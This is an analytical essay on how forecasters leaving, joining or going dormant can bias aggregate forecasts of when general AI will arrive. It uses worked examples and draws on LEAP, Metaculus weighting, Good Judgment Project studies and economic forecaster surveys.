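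The tournament provides better evidence that leaving can be related to opinion, because one group left more often than the other. Experts were much more likely than superforecasters to miss the closing survey, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. In that survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and the median expert gave 25%. If the institute had averaged the two groups together, and each group's mean equaled its median, the result would have been 19.3% with all 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and 18.2% with only the 78 superforecasters and 59 experts who responded.

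Losing a third of the experts and hardly any superforecasters would therefore have lowered the aggregate by about one percentage point. This kind of attrition is also the easiest to correct, since the organisers know who belongs to each group. Hadshar avoids the problem by reporting the groups separately.

Differences between kinds of expert are less of a concern in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers made similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. If the panel lost more policy researchers than economists, the expert median would probably barely change. But two economists can disagree by decades, and the similarity between groups doesn't help predict which economists will leave.

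The institute has the records for a better comparison. Its summary gives average Wave 1 answers on how much AI will affect society by 2040 for the 264 people who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, but doesn't compare them with the Wave 1 answers of people who were missing from Wave 8. That comparison would show whether leavers began with different opinions. It wouldn't show what they believe now, but a large difference at the start would be a good reason to ask them.

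### Evidence from American panel surveys

Long-running surveys of the American public have much better records of who leaves. Frankel and Hillygus, in *Looking Beyond Demographics* (2013), studied two of them. The American National Election Study ran an online panel with 21 waves in 2008 and 2009, and the General Social Survey interviewed people face to face in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Neither survey covered AI, and both drew on the general population, so their results are at best a guide to what might happen among AI forecasters.

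Earlier research had concentrated on demographics. Young people and people who live alone, for example, are more likely to leave a panel. Frankel and Hillygus found that the experience of taking part also mattered. In the online panel, people who complained about the first survey when invited to comment were more likely to leave. People without internet access at home, who had to answer through a clumsy television device, were also more likely to leave. In the face-to-face survey, people were more likely to stay if they had an experienced interviewer, or if the interviewer had rated them as cooperative.

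People who joined the online panel only for the money were also more likely to drop out. This is consistent with LEAP, where superforecasters took part more reliably than better-paid experts, although nobody has shown that experts join LEAP for the money. Frankel and Hillygus found no consistent relationship between interview length and dropping out. LEAP's 44-minute surveys may therefore deter people less than their length suggests, but most of the interviews in these studies required much less thought than a set of probability forecasts.

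Interest in the subject is the predictor of attrition most relevant to AI questions. Frankel and Hillygus cite Olson and Witt, who found that people interested in politics were more likely to stay in the election study from 1964 to 2004. They also cite Larry Bartels, who found that people who stayed in the 1992 to 1996 panel were more interested in politics and more likely to vote, but that there was rather little evidence of significant bias overall.

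Those two findings are compatible. If politically interested people stay, a panel will overestimate interest in politics and election turnout, but it may still be accurate on subjects that have little to do with either. An AI panel may be less accurate, because people who are very interested in AI may be the ones who expect it to change the world soon, and the panel is trying to estimate when general AI will arrive. Bartels's reassuring result would apply to an AI panel only if interest in AI were weakly related to the dates people expect.

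### Which way different reasons would push the aggregate

Forecasters could leave for several reasons. The effect depends on the reason and on whether an aggregate drops absent people, as LEAP does, or keeps their old forecasts, as Metaculus does.

| Who leaves | Panel that drops absent members | Platform that keeps old forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| People who are tired of the work | No consistent bias | Out of date if leavers have since changed their minds |
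| People who have settled on a view | Biased only if they lean one way | Little or no bias while their views hold |
| People who disagree with the group | Moves towards the majority if dissenters lean one way | Little bias while their views hold |
| People who find AI dull | Too early if they expect AI later than the rest | Out of date if leavers have since changed their minds |
| Researchers at leading AI companies who are too busy | Too late if they expect AI sooner than the rest | Too late if they have moved to earlier dates since leaving |

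Forecasters who stop because they have settled on a view and become bored do the least harm to a platform, because their old forecasts are still a fair record of their opinions. In a panel, their departure would bias the median only if people who settle early tend to fall on one side of it.

Discouragement works differently because it can drive out the people who disagree most with the group. Organisers of a Delphi study show anonymous participants the group's answers between rounds and invite them to reconsider. The answers usually draw closer together. This can happen because participants persuade one another, but also because those furthest from the median get tired of defending themselves and stop replying. If dissenters leave from both ends in equal numbers, the only effect is that the group looks more united than it is. If most of those who leave expect AI much sooner than everyone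 else, the remaining group will settle on a later date.

This explanation doesn't easily account for LEAP's early losses. The institute first published results from Waves 1 to 3 in November 2025, after all three had closed. Unless it had shared results privately, experts who dropped out before then couldn't have known how far their forecasts were from the median. The explanation is more plausible for the XPT, where participants spent months reading each other's arguments and the experts, who disagreed with the superforecasters, had more absentees at the end. But the experts may also have had less spare time and less interest in forecasting tournaments than the superforecasters, who had excelled at them before.

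If overwork led staff at AI companies to drop out, the aggregate would shift the other way, towards later dates. These researchers seem hard to recruit, since staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but only 8% of those who responded. It is less clear whether they are also quick to leave. LEAP's industry group lost about three of its 57 members between Waves 2 and 3, about the same rate as other experts.

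Even if industry professionals left more often, the effect might be modest. Suppose they made up a tenth of a panel, all of them left, and they would now give dates averaging ten years earlier than everyone else's. The panel's mean would then be one year too late. The error would be larger only if the leavers made up more of the panel or their views differed more from those of the people who stayed. Murphy and colleagues found that industry professionals forecast much like other experts, which gives no sign of such a gap, although the finding covers only those who found time to answer.

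A panel's records could help distinguish these reasons for leaving. If dissenters leave, their last forecasts should lie further from the median than those of people who stay. If people leave after settling on a view, they should have stopped revising their forecasts before they stopped answering. Fatigue and overwork should show up as shorter written explanations and less time on each survey. The institute collects forecasts, explanations and completion times for every wave, so it could check all of this without contacting anyone. It would be harder to identify someone like the researcher who moved from 2045 to 2029 and then quit, because her last forecast, explanation and completion time would all look ordinary.

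## Whether the people who stay forecast better

The people who leave may well be the weaker forecasters. Someone who forecasts once, after two minutes' thought, probably adds more noise than information, while people who come back every month follow the news, notice mistakes and learn from past scores. If leavers and stayers differ in this way, the last step of the argument against these aggregates fails.

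Most of the evidence comes from geopolitical tournaments rather than AI questions. Much of it is from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters and won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions stayed open for a median of 81 days.

### Activity and accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, analysed 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They measured error with the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. The score is based on the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, with a moderate correlation of −0.32 between revision frequency and error. If both measures follow bell curves, a random member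 of the half who revised most would be more accurate than a random member of the other half about 65% of the time.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite an earlier analysis of the project, in which Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters tended to have lower error if they revised their forecasts more often (a correlation of −0.49) or deliberated longer (−0.30).

But people who answered more questions were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions and error. Mellers and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in the same direction (0.07). An "active" forecaster can therefore be someone who answers everything on a platform or someone who follows a few questions closely, and the first may be less accurate. Re-entering an unchanged forecast had almost no relationship with accuracy (0.03), so Ruth's yearly reaffirmation would not be a sign of skill. People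 who rated themselves as more conscientious also did slightly worse (0.13).

A later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, suggests that activity says most about skill when people choose how many forecasts to make. Among the volunteers in its first season, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, until about 40 questions had resolved. In the second season, the organisers paid people for weekly sessions and required at least five forecasts in each, which made activity more uniform. Past accuracy was then the better predictor from the start. LEAP also pays its members for each survey they complete, so their activity may reveal less about their skill than a Metaculus user's does.

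### What happens when occasional forecasters are excluded

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether an aggregate improves without its occasional contributors in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They mainly studied whether a language model can judge forecasters' written explanations, and as part of that work they compared aggregates of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts under three participation thresholds.

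The first of the three participation thresholds had no minimum. The moderate threshold required at least five scored questions in the previous season and at least five forecasts with explanations of ten words or more in the current season. The strictest required at least ten of each. For each question, the researchers combined the first thirty forecasts from people who met the threshold.

The aggregates generally became more accurate when the researchers introduced the moderate threshold, and changed comparatively little when they raised it to ten. Karvetski and colleagues think accuracy probably improved because accurate forecasters tend to be more active and the moderate threshold removed many people who had contributed little.

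This supports excluding occasional forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about attrition. Anyone who quit between seasons was missing from the next season's aggregates under every threshold. The thresholds removed newcomers and light participants, many of whom were joining rather than leaving.

Every aggregate also started from thirty forecasts, however strict the threshold, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by having fewer forecasters. Some of the improvement may come from differences in the questions used at each threshold. The researchers kept a question only if thirty eligible forecasts arrived within two weeks of its opening, and fewer questions probably met that condition when fewer people were eligible.

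Occasional forecasters were about average. Karvetski and colleagues scored people relative to everyone who forecast on the same questions, counting each person once per season. Those who explained their forecasts on at least ten questions were 0.13 standard deviations better than average. Everyone who did so on at least one question, including the first group, was 0.06 better. These figures imply that people who explained forecasts on one to nine questions scored about −0.01, so an aggregate that lost them would lose ordinary forecasters.

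### Scores that reward staying

Part of the relationship between activity and accuracy comes from how tournaments keep score. The Good Judgment Project scored people for each day a question was open and carried their latest forecast forward until they changed it. Suppose two people both give an event a 50% chance on the first day of a 100-day question. Halfway through, news makes the event almost certain. One of them moves to 95%, while the other has stopped logging in. When the event happens, the person who updated has an average Brier score of 0.13, and the person who stopped has 0.25.

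Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's average accuracy score by the share of the season's questions that the person had answered, so their measure of accuracy also rewards participation. A forecaster who was 0.4 standard deviations better than average would score 0.32 after answering 80% of the questions, but 0.08 after answering 20%. The adjustment is sensible for their purpose, because it stops a few lucky forecasts from looking like great skill.

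On that measure, the average number of forecasts someone made per question had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, which later revisions can't improve. Single forecasts are very noisy, and the correlation for past accuracy fell almost as steeply, from 0.70 to 0.13, so the drop doesn't show that nearly all of the apparent skill came from updating. People who revised often seem to have made somewhat better first forecasts too.

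Active forecasters therefore appear to have more ability and fresher information. Only the difference in ability is a reason to expect leavers to forecast badly if they came back. The person who stopped at 50% might well have said 95% if someone had told them the news and asked again. Their poor score reflects an outdated forecast, so it is weak evidence about their judgement.

A platform that keeps dormant forecasts might become more accurate by removing them, even if the people who made them were excellent forecasters. A panel, however, benefits from attrition only if the people who leave would now forecast worse than those who stay, or if their errors would make the average worse.

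### When better forecasters make a worse aggregate

A group of better forecasters can still produce a worse average. Averaging cancels out errors that people make independently, but not errors that they share. Suppose each of n forecasters has a typical error of s years (technically, the root mean square error), and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is then

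s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

A group of 20 people might have a typical error of six years, and a group of 10 a typical error of four.

| Group | Typical individual error | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 forecasters | 6 years | 0.1 | 2.3 years |
| 10 better forecasters | 4 years | 0.1 | 1.7 years |
| 10 better forecasters who think alike | 4 years | 0.5 | 3.0 years |

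The smaller group is more accurate than the larger one when its members are equally independent, but less accurate when its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Recruiting more people who think the same way would barely help. Even a group of a thousand would have a typical error of 2.8 years, still worse than the group of 20 less accurate forecasters.

Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a more extreme case, in which 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters give identical answers and the twentieth gives a very different one. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, while the twentieth knows something they don't. A contribution score compares the accuracy of the aggregate with and without each forecaster, so it shows the twentieth forecaster's value to the group, which an individual accuracy score doesn't.

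A small group of good forecasters can be more accurate than a larger group. Karvetski and colleagues also tried keeping only ten or twenty of the thirty forecasts on each question. Some of the clearest improvements came from choosing the people who had been most accurate in the previous season. Improvements were harder to achieve when they combined forecasts with a median instead of a mean, so removing weak forecasters may help less on AI questions, where most aggregates are medians.

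The researchers in that test selected people for accuracy, whereas people may keep forecasting on an AI question for other reasons, such as enthusiasm for AI or spare time. People who have followed the same question for six years may also have read many of the same articles and each other's comments. If this makes their errors more alike, the aggregate forecast could become less accurate even as the average forecaster improves.

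### From short questions to AI timelines

Until general AI arrives, the only evidence that the remaining forecasters are better at predicting it is their record on other questions. Skill carries over to some extent. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one season and another at about 0.45. They also cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, which compared performance on short-term and long-term questions. The correlation was 0.53 for calibration (how closely people's probabilities match how often events happen) and 0.44 for discrimination (how well they separate events that happen from those that don't).

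These correlations are high enough that a good short-term record has some predictive value. But Tetlock could calculate them only for questions whose outcomes he knew, and the experts were forecasting politics. Atanasov and Himmelstein themselves expect accuracy records to add little at first in a public tournament on existential risk, because its questions last from several months to a hundred years and few resolve early.

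The XPT is a more direct test because it included AI questions with near-term answers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

Experts were much more likely than superforecasters to miss the tournament's closing survey. If the people most likely to stay were also the best forecasters, the superforecasters should have scored clearly better. There is no sign of this in the scores, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest difference. The scores also cover each group as a whole, so they don't show whether the experts who left were better or worse forecasters than the experts who stayed.

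Both groups underestimated AI progress, which is a bigger problem for the idea that attrition is harmless, because averaging can't remove an error that forecasters share. On those AI questions, the tournament would have gained little by replacing an average expert with an average superforecaster, and more by keeping anyone who expected faster progress. If such people left because they were busy building AI systems, the tournament would have lost some of its most useful forecasters.

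### Why skill and opinion are hard to separate

It is hard to compare leavers with stayers by their accuracy on AI questions that have already resolved, because that accuracy reflects their general view of AI as well as their forecasting skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, analysed forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected advanced AI to arrive early also predicted stronger performance by AI systems on benchmarks, which are standardised tests.

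Suppose forecasters with early timelines expect the best system to score 80% on a benchmark by the end of the year, and those with late timelines expect 60%. If the best system scores 78%, the first group is off by 2 points and the second by 18. If it scores 62%, the errors are reversed. Which group looks more skilled depends on how fast AI progressed that year, even though the forecasters' ability is the same in both cases.

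Adding questions about more benchmarks gives only limited extra evidence of forecasting skill, because scores will probably rise on many benchmarks at once if AI improves quickly. Someone who expected rapid progress could then be right ten times for essentially one reason. Ten political questions about different countries would be a better test of general forecasting skill, but a weaker test of how well the person understands AI.

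After a year of rapid progress, an organiser might conclude from the forecasters' scores that those who left had been poor forecasters. If most of them had late timelines, their departure would also have moved the panel's date for general AI earlier. Whether that made the date more accurate depends on how well benchmark progress predicts when general AI will arrive. Someone who expected both rapid progress and early general AI deserves some credit when the rapid progress happens. But another forecaster could have predicted the benchmark scores just as well and still expect general AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks leave out the hardest parts.

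Researchers have developed ways to estimate skill before questions resolve, but these estimates, too, can reflect opinion rather than skill. Proxy scoring, for example, compares each person's forecasts with the consensus. It worked well in the Good Judgment Project, where Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.60 between people's distance from the consensus on one set of questions and their error on another. They consider such methods especially promising for long-term questions, but warn that the methods may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. If the XPT had used proxy scores, a forecaster who correctly expected faster AI progress than everyone else would have received a worse score for it.

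Ability tests that people take before they start forecasting avoid some of these problems, because the scores don't depend on how long people stay or what they think about AI. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of −0.27 between forecasting error and a combined score on tests of reasoning and numeracy. A panel that tested everyone at the start could later compare the scores of those who left and those who stayed. The correlation is too weak to judge any one person's forecasts, but the comparison could show whether those who left were less able as a group.

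## How much weight the remaining forecasters carry

The effect of the remaining forecasters on the aggregate depends on how much weight their forecasts carry, whether they are better than the people who left or just different. The third step of the argument against these aggregates is that, depending on how they weight forecasts, they either give too little weight to people who left or count opinions those people no longer hold.

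### What it means to dominate an aggregate

A group dominates an aggregate if changing its forecasts can move the aggregate across most of its range, while changing everyone else's forecasts cannot. An analyst can check this by moving the group's forecasts to each end of the scale while holding everyone else's fixed, then moving everyone else's while holding the group's fixed.

A group with more than half of the weight can move a mean more than everyone else combined. If answers can range from 0 to 100%, a group with 80% of the weight can move the mean by up to 80 percentage points, and everyone else can move it by up to 20.

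When forecasts are combined by weighted median, a group with more than half of the weight can put the median anywhere by agreeing on a forecast. Everyone else can move it only between two percentiles of the group's own forecasts, for the same reason that leavers can shift a panel's median only so far. If the group has 80% of the weight, those limits are its 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles, which are close together if the group mostly agrees. But if half of the group says 10% and the other half says 90%, the people with the remaining 20% of the weight can move the median from 10% to 90%, so the larger group doesn't control the median despite having four times the weight.

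### The same crowd under different rules

Suppose 1,800 people have forecast when general AI will arrive, and 100 of them still follow the question. The other 1,700 forecasts are dormant, and their dates are spread evenly from 2035 to 2075.

If every forecast counts equally, the 100 active forecasters have 5.6% of the weight. Even if they all move to 2030 after a year of rapid progress, the median of all 1,800 forecasts will be about 2054, only about a year earlier than the dormant forecasts' median of 2055.

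If the platform gives the active group 80% of the weight, each active forecaster counts as much as 68 dormant ones. If all 100 active forecasters say 2030, the median is 2030, whatever the other 1,700 once said. The aggregate is then up to date, but it barely reflects the opinions of 94% of its contributors.

The effective number of forecasters measures how concentrated the weight is. It is the number of equally weighted forecasters who would give the same concentration, and it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights it is 1,800. When the active group has 80% of the weight, each active forecaster has 0.8% and each dormant one has about 0.012%, so the effective number is about 156.

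Metaculus uses a rule of the second kind. It numbers people's latest forecasts from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest has 1.2% of the weight and the newest 57 have half. The table assumes that the 100 active forecasters made the 100 newest forecasts.

| Rule | Active group's share | Effective number | Where the median must lie |
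|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.6% | 1,800 | 47th to 53rd percentile of the dormant forecasts |
| 80% to the active group | 80% | 156 | 37.5th to 62.5th percentile of the active forecasts |
| Metaculus's formula | 71% | 164 | 29th to 71st percentile of the active forecasts, counted by weight |

Under Metaculus's formula, the effective number of forecasters grows only with the square root of the crowd's size. A question with 450 forecasters has an effective number of about 79, and quadrupling the crowd to 1,800 roughly doubles it. Metaculus says about √N people in a crowd of N must forecast or update to change the aggregate substantially. For 1,800 forecasters, that is about 42 people, who would have 40% of the weight.

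The formula uses the order of the forecasts and ignores their age. If everyone abandoned a question in 2021, the last 100 forecasts would still have 71% of the weight today. Recency weighting therefore protects an aggregate from old opinions only while new forecasts keep arriving.

### Concentration is not independence

An effective number of 156 is not reassuring by itself, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread, not who has it. The equal-weight rule has the highest possible effective number, 1,800, even though 1,700 people in the crowd have stopped paying attention.

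It also doesn't show whether people's errors are independent. If everyone's typical error is the same size and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then an average with an effective number of n is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.1, an effective number of 156 is worth about nine independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth about two. Nobody can measure the correlation for general AI until there are outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

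### Where the weight lies on the general AI question

The rise in Metaculus's displayed total suggests that at least about 400 of the forecasts on the general AI question are newer than February 2025 and at most about 1,500 are older. If few people have withdrawn and Metaculus applies its formula as published, the older forecasts together have less than 1% of the weight.

Omar's forgotten forecast is still on record, but it has less than 0.01% of the weight. On a question this large, recency weighting comes very close to deleting old forecasts. The main risk is therefore that people who left might now disagree with the recent forecasters, the same risk a panel faces when it drops absent members.

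The total number of forecasters rose from 1.8k to 1.9k in the year to October 2026, which suggests about 100 newcomers, although rounding means there could have been anywhere from almost none to about 200. If there were 100, the newest 100 forecasts are all less than a year old and have about 70% of the weight. Newcomers have most of that weight if hardly any earlier forecasters revised their forecasts that year, and much less of it if hundreds did.

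Settling this would require records of individual forecasts, but Metaculus's public data output provides only aggregates and counts. An analyst would need an anonymous identifier for each forecaster, the time of every forecast, reaffirmation and withdrawal, and the forecasts themselves. The identifiers and times would be enough to calculate the effective number and newcomers' share of the weight. The forecasts would show whether any group dominates, because that also depends on how closely its members agree. Metaculus has made user-level data available to researchers who ask, so an analyst may only need to request it.

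### How concentrated forecasting activity is

*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* is the closest thing to a test of whether individual forecasters dominate the aggregate across Metaculus as a whole. A Metaculus employee recalculated the aggregate on each yes-or-no question without each forecaster in turn and compared the accuracy scores. More than 90% of contributions changed the aggregate's Brier score by no more than 2%, but a single person could improve or worsen the score by 5 to 10% even on questions with over 100 forecasters.

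Recency weighting probably explains part of this. Among 100 forecasts, the newest has about 5% of the weight under Metaculus's formula, compared with 1% under equal weights. Forecasters who repeat the current median could also affect the score, because they make the aggregate slower to move when later forecasters disagree.

The average contribution made the aggregate slightly more accurate, but the average user made it slightly less accurate. Both can be true because prolific users count many times in the first average and only once in the second. Most people who had forecast on at least 100 questions improved the aggregate. The employee describes the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't show how much weight prolific users have on any AI question.

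PredictionBook, a smaller site where hobbyists record predictions, has public records for individual users. In a sample of about 47,500 predictions by 1,846 people, the 76 most active users (4%) made 68% of the predictions, and a third of users made only one. Three people made 51% of all updates, and one of them made 34%. If activity on the general AI question were similar, a handful of people would account for most of the revisions. But they couldn't dominate a Metaculus aggregate by updating every day, because only each person's latest forecast counts. Frequent updates would keep their forecasts among the newest, so together they would have a few percent of the weight.

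These figures cover all of PredictionBook's topics, and people can use a site regularly without following any particular question for long. Good Judgment Inc's dataset *Good Judgment Open* (2024), from a public forecasting site that covers mostly geopolitics, has 698 forecasts by 242 users, but its published description doesn't show how unevenly the forecasts were spread among users.

### How accuracy changes with the number of forecasters

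Losing forecasters would matter less if a small group could forecast nearly as accurately as a large one. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* compares the accuracy of Metaculus aggregates on questions with different numbers of forecasters. Accuracy improved most over the first few forecasters and only slowly after about ten. On average, doubling the number of forecasters lowered the Brier score by about 0.012, a small improvement given that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

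Questions with more forecasters may also be easier, which would exaggerate the benefit of a crowd. Resampling avoids this problem by comparing groups of different sizes on the same question. An analyst takes a question with at least 150 forecasters, draws random groups of 5, 10, 20 or 50 thousands of times, and scores each group's aggregate. On Metaculus, the average score kept improving as the groups grew, by a similar or slightly smaller proportion with each doubling. Scores also became much more consistent between draws as groups grew to about 30 people, but consistency changed little beyond that. Some of the gain probably came from timing, because a small random group is more likely to miss the latest forecasts.

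These results suggest that losing people at random does little harm to a large crowd. In early 2023, the average AI question on Metaculus had about 105 forecasters, and LEAP had 277 experts in its second wave. Either crowd could lose half its members at random and still have more than 30. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a much smaller margin, with only 12 to 15 experts on one of its main AGI questions.

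Resampling drops forecasters at random, so it measures the effect of having fewer forecasters but not the effect of having different ones. Forecasters who actually leave are not a random sample, and resampling cannot show what happens if most of them expected AI to arrive late.

Across 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions on all topics, the correlation between the number of forecasters and the Brier score was −0.08, so bigger crowds did very slightly better. Across 33 AI questions it was 0.07, so bigger crowds did slightly worse, but with so few questions this could easily be chance.

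### Whether a small attentive group is enough

Someone who wants the best available forecast of general AI might not mind if 100 people determine the result, because they may prefer 100 people who followed this year's developments to 1,700 who last looked at the question in 2021. On this view, recency weighting works as intended, and the original crowd's opinions are of historical interest.

There is decent evidence from shorter questions that giving some forecasts more weight than others improves accuracy. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, weighting recent forecasts more heavily produced more accurate aggregates than equal weighting, and weighting by forecasters' track records did better still. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that small elite crowds were more accurate than large crowds in a multi-year forecasting competition.

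The organisers of that competition selected elite forecasters for their performance, whereas recency weighting selects whoever forecast last. Even a good track record doesn't guarantee that a small group will beat a larger crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares small groups of top Metaculus forecasters with the site's whole crowd on yes-or-no questions, and tentatively advises readers who must choose between the two to consider the crowd. A comment on the post cites Mannes's 2014 research, which found that select crowds did better across 90 data sets, but not by much.

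Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for this aggregate and 0.108 for the ordinary one. The difference was much larger on AI questions. By March 2023, the skill-weighted aggregate had scored 0.168 on them and the ordinary one 0.237, not much better than answering 50% every time. This suggests that which forecasters get the most weight matters a good deal on AI questions, although the gap may reflect a few dozen outcomes that mostly depended on how fast AI was improving. Metaculus retired the skill-weighted version in November 2024.

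None of this evidence comes from questions that stay open for decades. In early 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved questions on which anyone could score a forecast made five years before the outcome. Recent forecasts have an advantage on a question that closes next month because they can take last week's news into account. That news may be much less useful for predicting whether general AI will arrive in 2032 or 2050, so giving recent forecasts more weight on such a question could mostly add noise.

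A small group is therefore enough for a reader who wants accuracy, provided its members forecast well and make reasonably independent errors, but not for a reader who wants to know what everyone in the displayed total currently thinks. Recency weighting also doesn't reliably give more weight to attentive forecasters. Ruth still agrees with her 2021 forecast but has never reaffirmed it, so someone who forecasts for the first time today, after reading one headline, would have at least 130 times her weight, and probably far more.

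## Telling changed minds from a changed crowd

When the published date for general AI moves from 2051 to 2041, forecasters may have changed their minds, or some may have left and others joined. This turnover can move the aggregate by years even if nobody has revised a forecast. It can also keep the aggregate unchanged while everyone who stayed revises theirs.

### Splitting the change in a mean

The change in a mean separates exactly into three parts. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' means at the earlier and later dates, D the leavers' mean at the earlier date, and J the joiners' mean at the later date. Leavers are a share m of the earlier crowd and joiners a share j of the later one. The overall mean then changes by

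(S₂ − S₁) + j × (J − S₂) − m × (D − S₁)

Suppose 70 people forecast when general AI will arrive. Later, 28 of them have left and 18 newcomers have joined, leaving a crowd of 60. The 42 who stayed have moved their forecast from 2045 to 2043. Those who left had said 2060, and the newcomers say 2035. The mean forecast falls from 2051 to 2040.6.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the mean |
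|---|---|---|
| Stayers revise their forecasts | 2043 − 2045 | 2 years earlier |
| Joiners expect AI sooner than stayers | 0.3 × (2035 − 2043) | 2.4 years earlier |
| Leavers had expected AI later than stayers | −0.4 × (2060 − 2045) | 6 years earlier |
| Total | | 10.4 years earlier |

Only 2 of the 10.4 years come from recorded changes of mind. The new figure isn't necessarily 8.4 years out, because the leavers may have changed their minds too. If they have also moved 2 years, to 2058, the original 70 people now average 2049, and the published mean is 8.4 years too early as a measure of their opinion. If the leavers have moved to 2040, the original group averages 2041.8, and the published mean is only about a year too early. The split explains why a published figure moved. The fourth step of the argument against these aggregates, that they differ from the target crowd's present view, also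 depends on what the leavers think now.

A changing crowd can also hide a change of mind. Suppose 60% of forecasters say 2045 and 40% say 2030, so the mean is 2039. The 40% then leave, the stayers move to 2037, and joiners who say 2045 make up a quarter of the new crowd. The mean is still 2039, although the stayers have moved by eight years. Election polls have a similar problem. Hillygus and Snell (2015) note in *Longitudinal Surveys* that about 5% of American voters are typically undecided at any point in a campaign, but that surveys which return to the same voters find it isn't always the same 5%.

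### Why medians do not split this way

Most AI aggregates are medians, and the separate effects of forecasters leaving and joining don't necessarily sum to their combined effect on a median. Suppose three stayers forecast 2035, 2045 and 2046, and two leavers had forecast 2060 and 2070. The median of the five is 2046. If the stayers keep their forecasts and two joiners who forecast 2030 and 2031 replace the leavers, the median becomes 2035, which is 11 years earlier. The departures alone or the arrivals alone would have moved it one year, to 2045.

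If the two leavers had gone and nobody had joined, the median would have been 2045, one year earlier. It would also have been 2045 if the joiners had arrived and nobody had left. Together, the two changes move the median by 11 years, because the middle position crosses a gap between 2045 and 2035 where there are no forecasts. An analyst would attribute one year of that shift to whichever change they applied first and ten years to the other, and neither order is more correct.

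The simplest remedy is to publish the median of the matched panel, the people who answered at both dates, beside the median of everyone. If the two medians move very differently, that shows the change in who answered affected the overall median, though the difference can't be divided neatly between people who left and people who joined.

### Changing membership in a survey of economists

Engelberg and colleagues made this comparison for the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, using its inflation forecasts from 1992 to 2006. About 34 people answered in an average quarter. A year later, about 9 of them did not answer and about 10 others did, so only 25 of the 43 or 44 people who answered at either date answered at both.

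Some of the 9 had only skipped a survey. Counting only the quarters between each person's first and last appearances, people who answered one survey also answered the one four quarters later 83% of the time. If that rate held here, the 25 people who answered again were part of about 30 who were still members, so about 5 of the 9 had skipped the survey and about 4 of the original 34 had left for good. Members who missed a survey answered the next quarter's survey half the time.

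Announcements of the results largely omitted this turnover. In February 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, announced that 50 forecasters expected the economy to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg and colleagues point out that 48 people had answered the previous survey and only 42 answered both, so six had left and eight had joined. In the extreme case, the six who left might all have been optimists and the eight who joined all pessimists.

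The three-part split suggests that this turnover explains little of the fall. If the bank's figures were means, turnover alone could have produced the whole 1.5-point drop only if the leavers were about 5.3 percentage points more optimistic than the stayers and the joiners 5.3 points more pessimistic. If the figures were medians, turnover could at most have moved the headline figure from about the 57th percentile of the stayers' forecasts to about the 40th, which would be a large drop only if the stayers disagreed widely.

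Over the whole period, median expected inflation moved in almost the same way from year to year whether the researchers used everyone who answered or only those who answered both times. Each forecaster also gave a range of likely inflation rates, as a measure of uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, these ranges narrowed among those who answered both times but widened in the published group. Someone reading only the aggregate would have concluded that economists were becoming less sure, even though those who answered both times were becoming more sure.

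A later study of the same survey, Clements's *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (2021), helps explain the difference. It examined 96 quarterly surveys from 1991 to 2014, with an average of 39 respondents and between one and two joiners and leavers each time. Clements compared the average errors of joiners, leavers and regulars within each quarter. Since everyone in a quarter was predicting the same outcome, equal average errors mean equal average forecasts. Joiners' central forecasts for growth and inflation didn't differ significantly from those of regulars, and leavers' differed only slightly, on growth in the current quarter. The gaps between stayers and the other two groups in the split were therefore close to zero on average, so turnover could change the average forecast only slightly.

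Joiners reported more uncertainty than regulars in most comparisons. In fourth-quarter surveys, the variance of their inflation forecasts was about 50% higher than the usual level. Forecasters' uncertainty was also more stable than their central forecasts. Engelberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the same person's uncertainty in surveys four years apart, compared with 0.11 for central forecasts. Replacing a confident economist with a cautious one could therefore keep the aggregate forecast wider for years.

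A gap that averages zero over 24 years may not be zero in any one quarter. In early 2007, the Philadelphia bank said that new entrants expected lower inflation than earlier participants, and that this had contributed to a fall in the long-term inflation forecast. Clements also cites work by López-Pérez suggesting that fewer people answer the European Central Bank's survey when the outlook is more uncertain. If the same is true of forecasters on AI questions, membership would change most in the months after surprising news, when readers most want to know whether opinions have changed.

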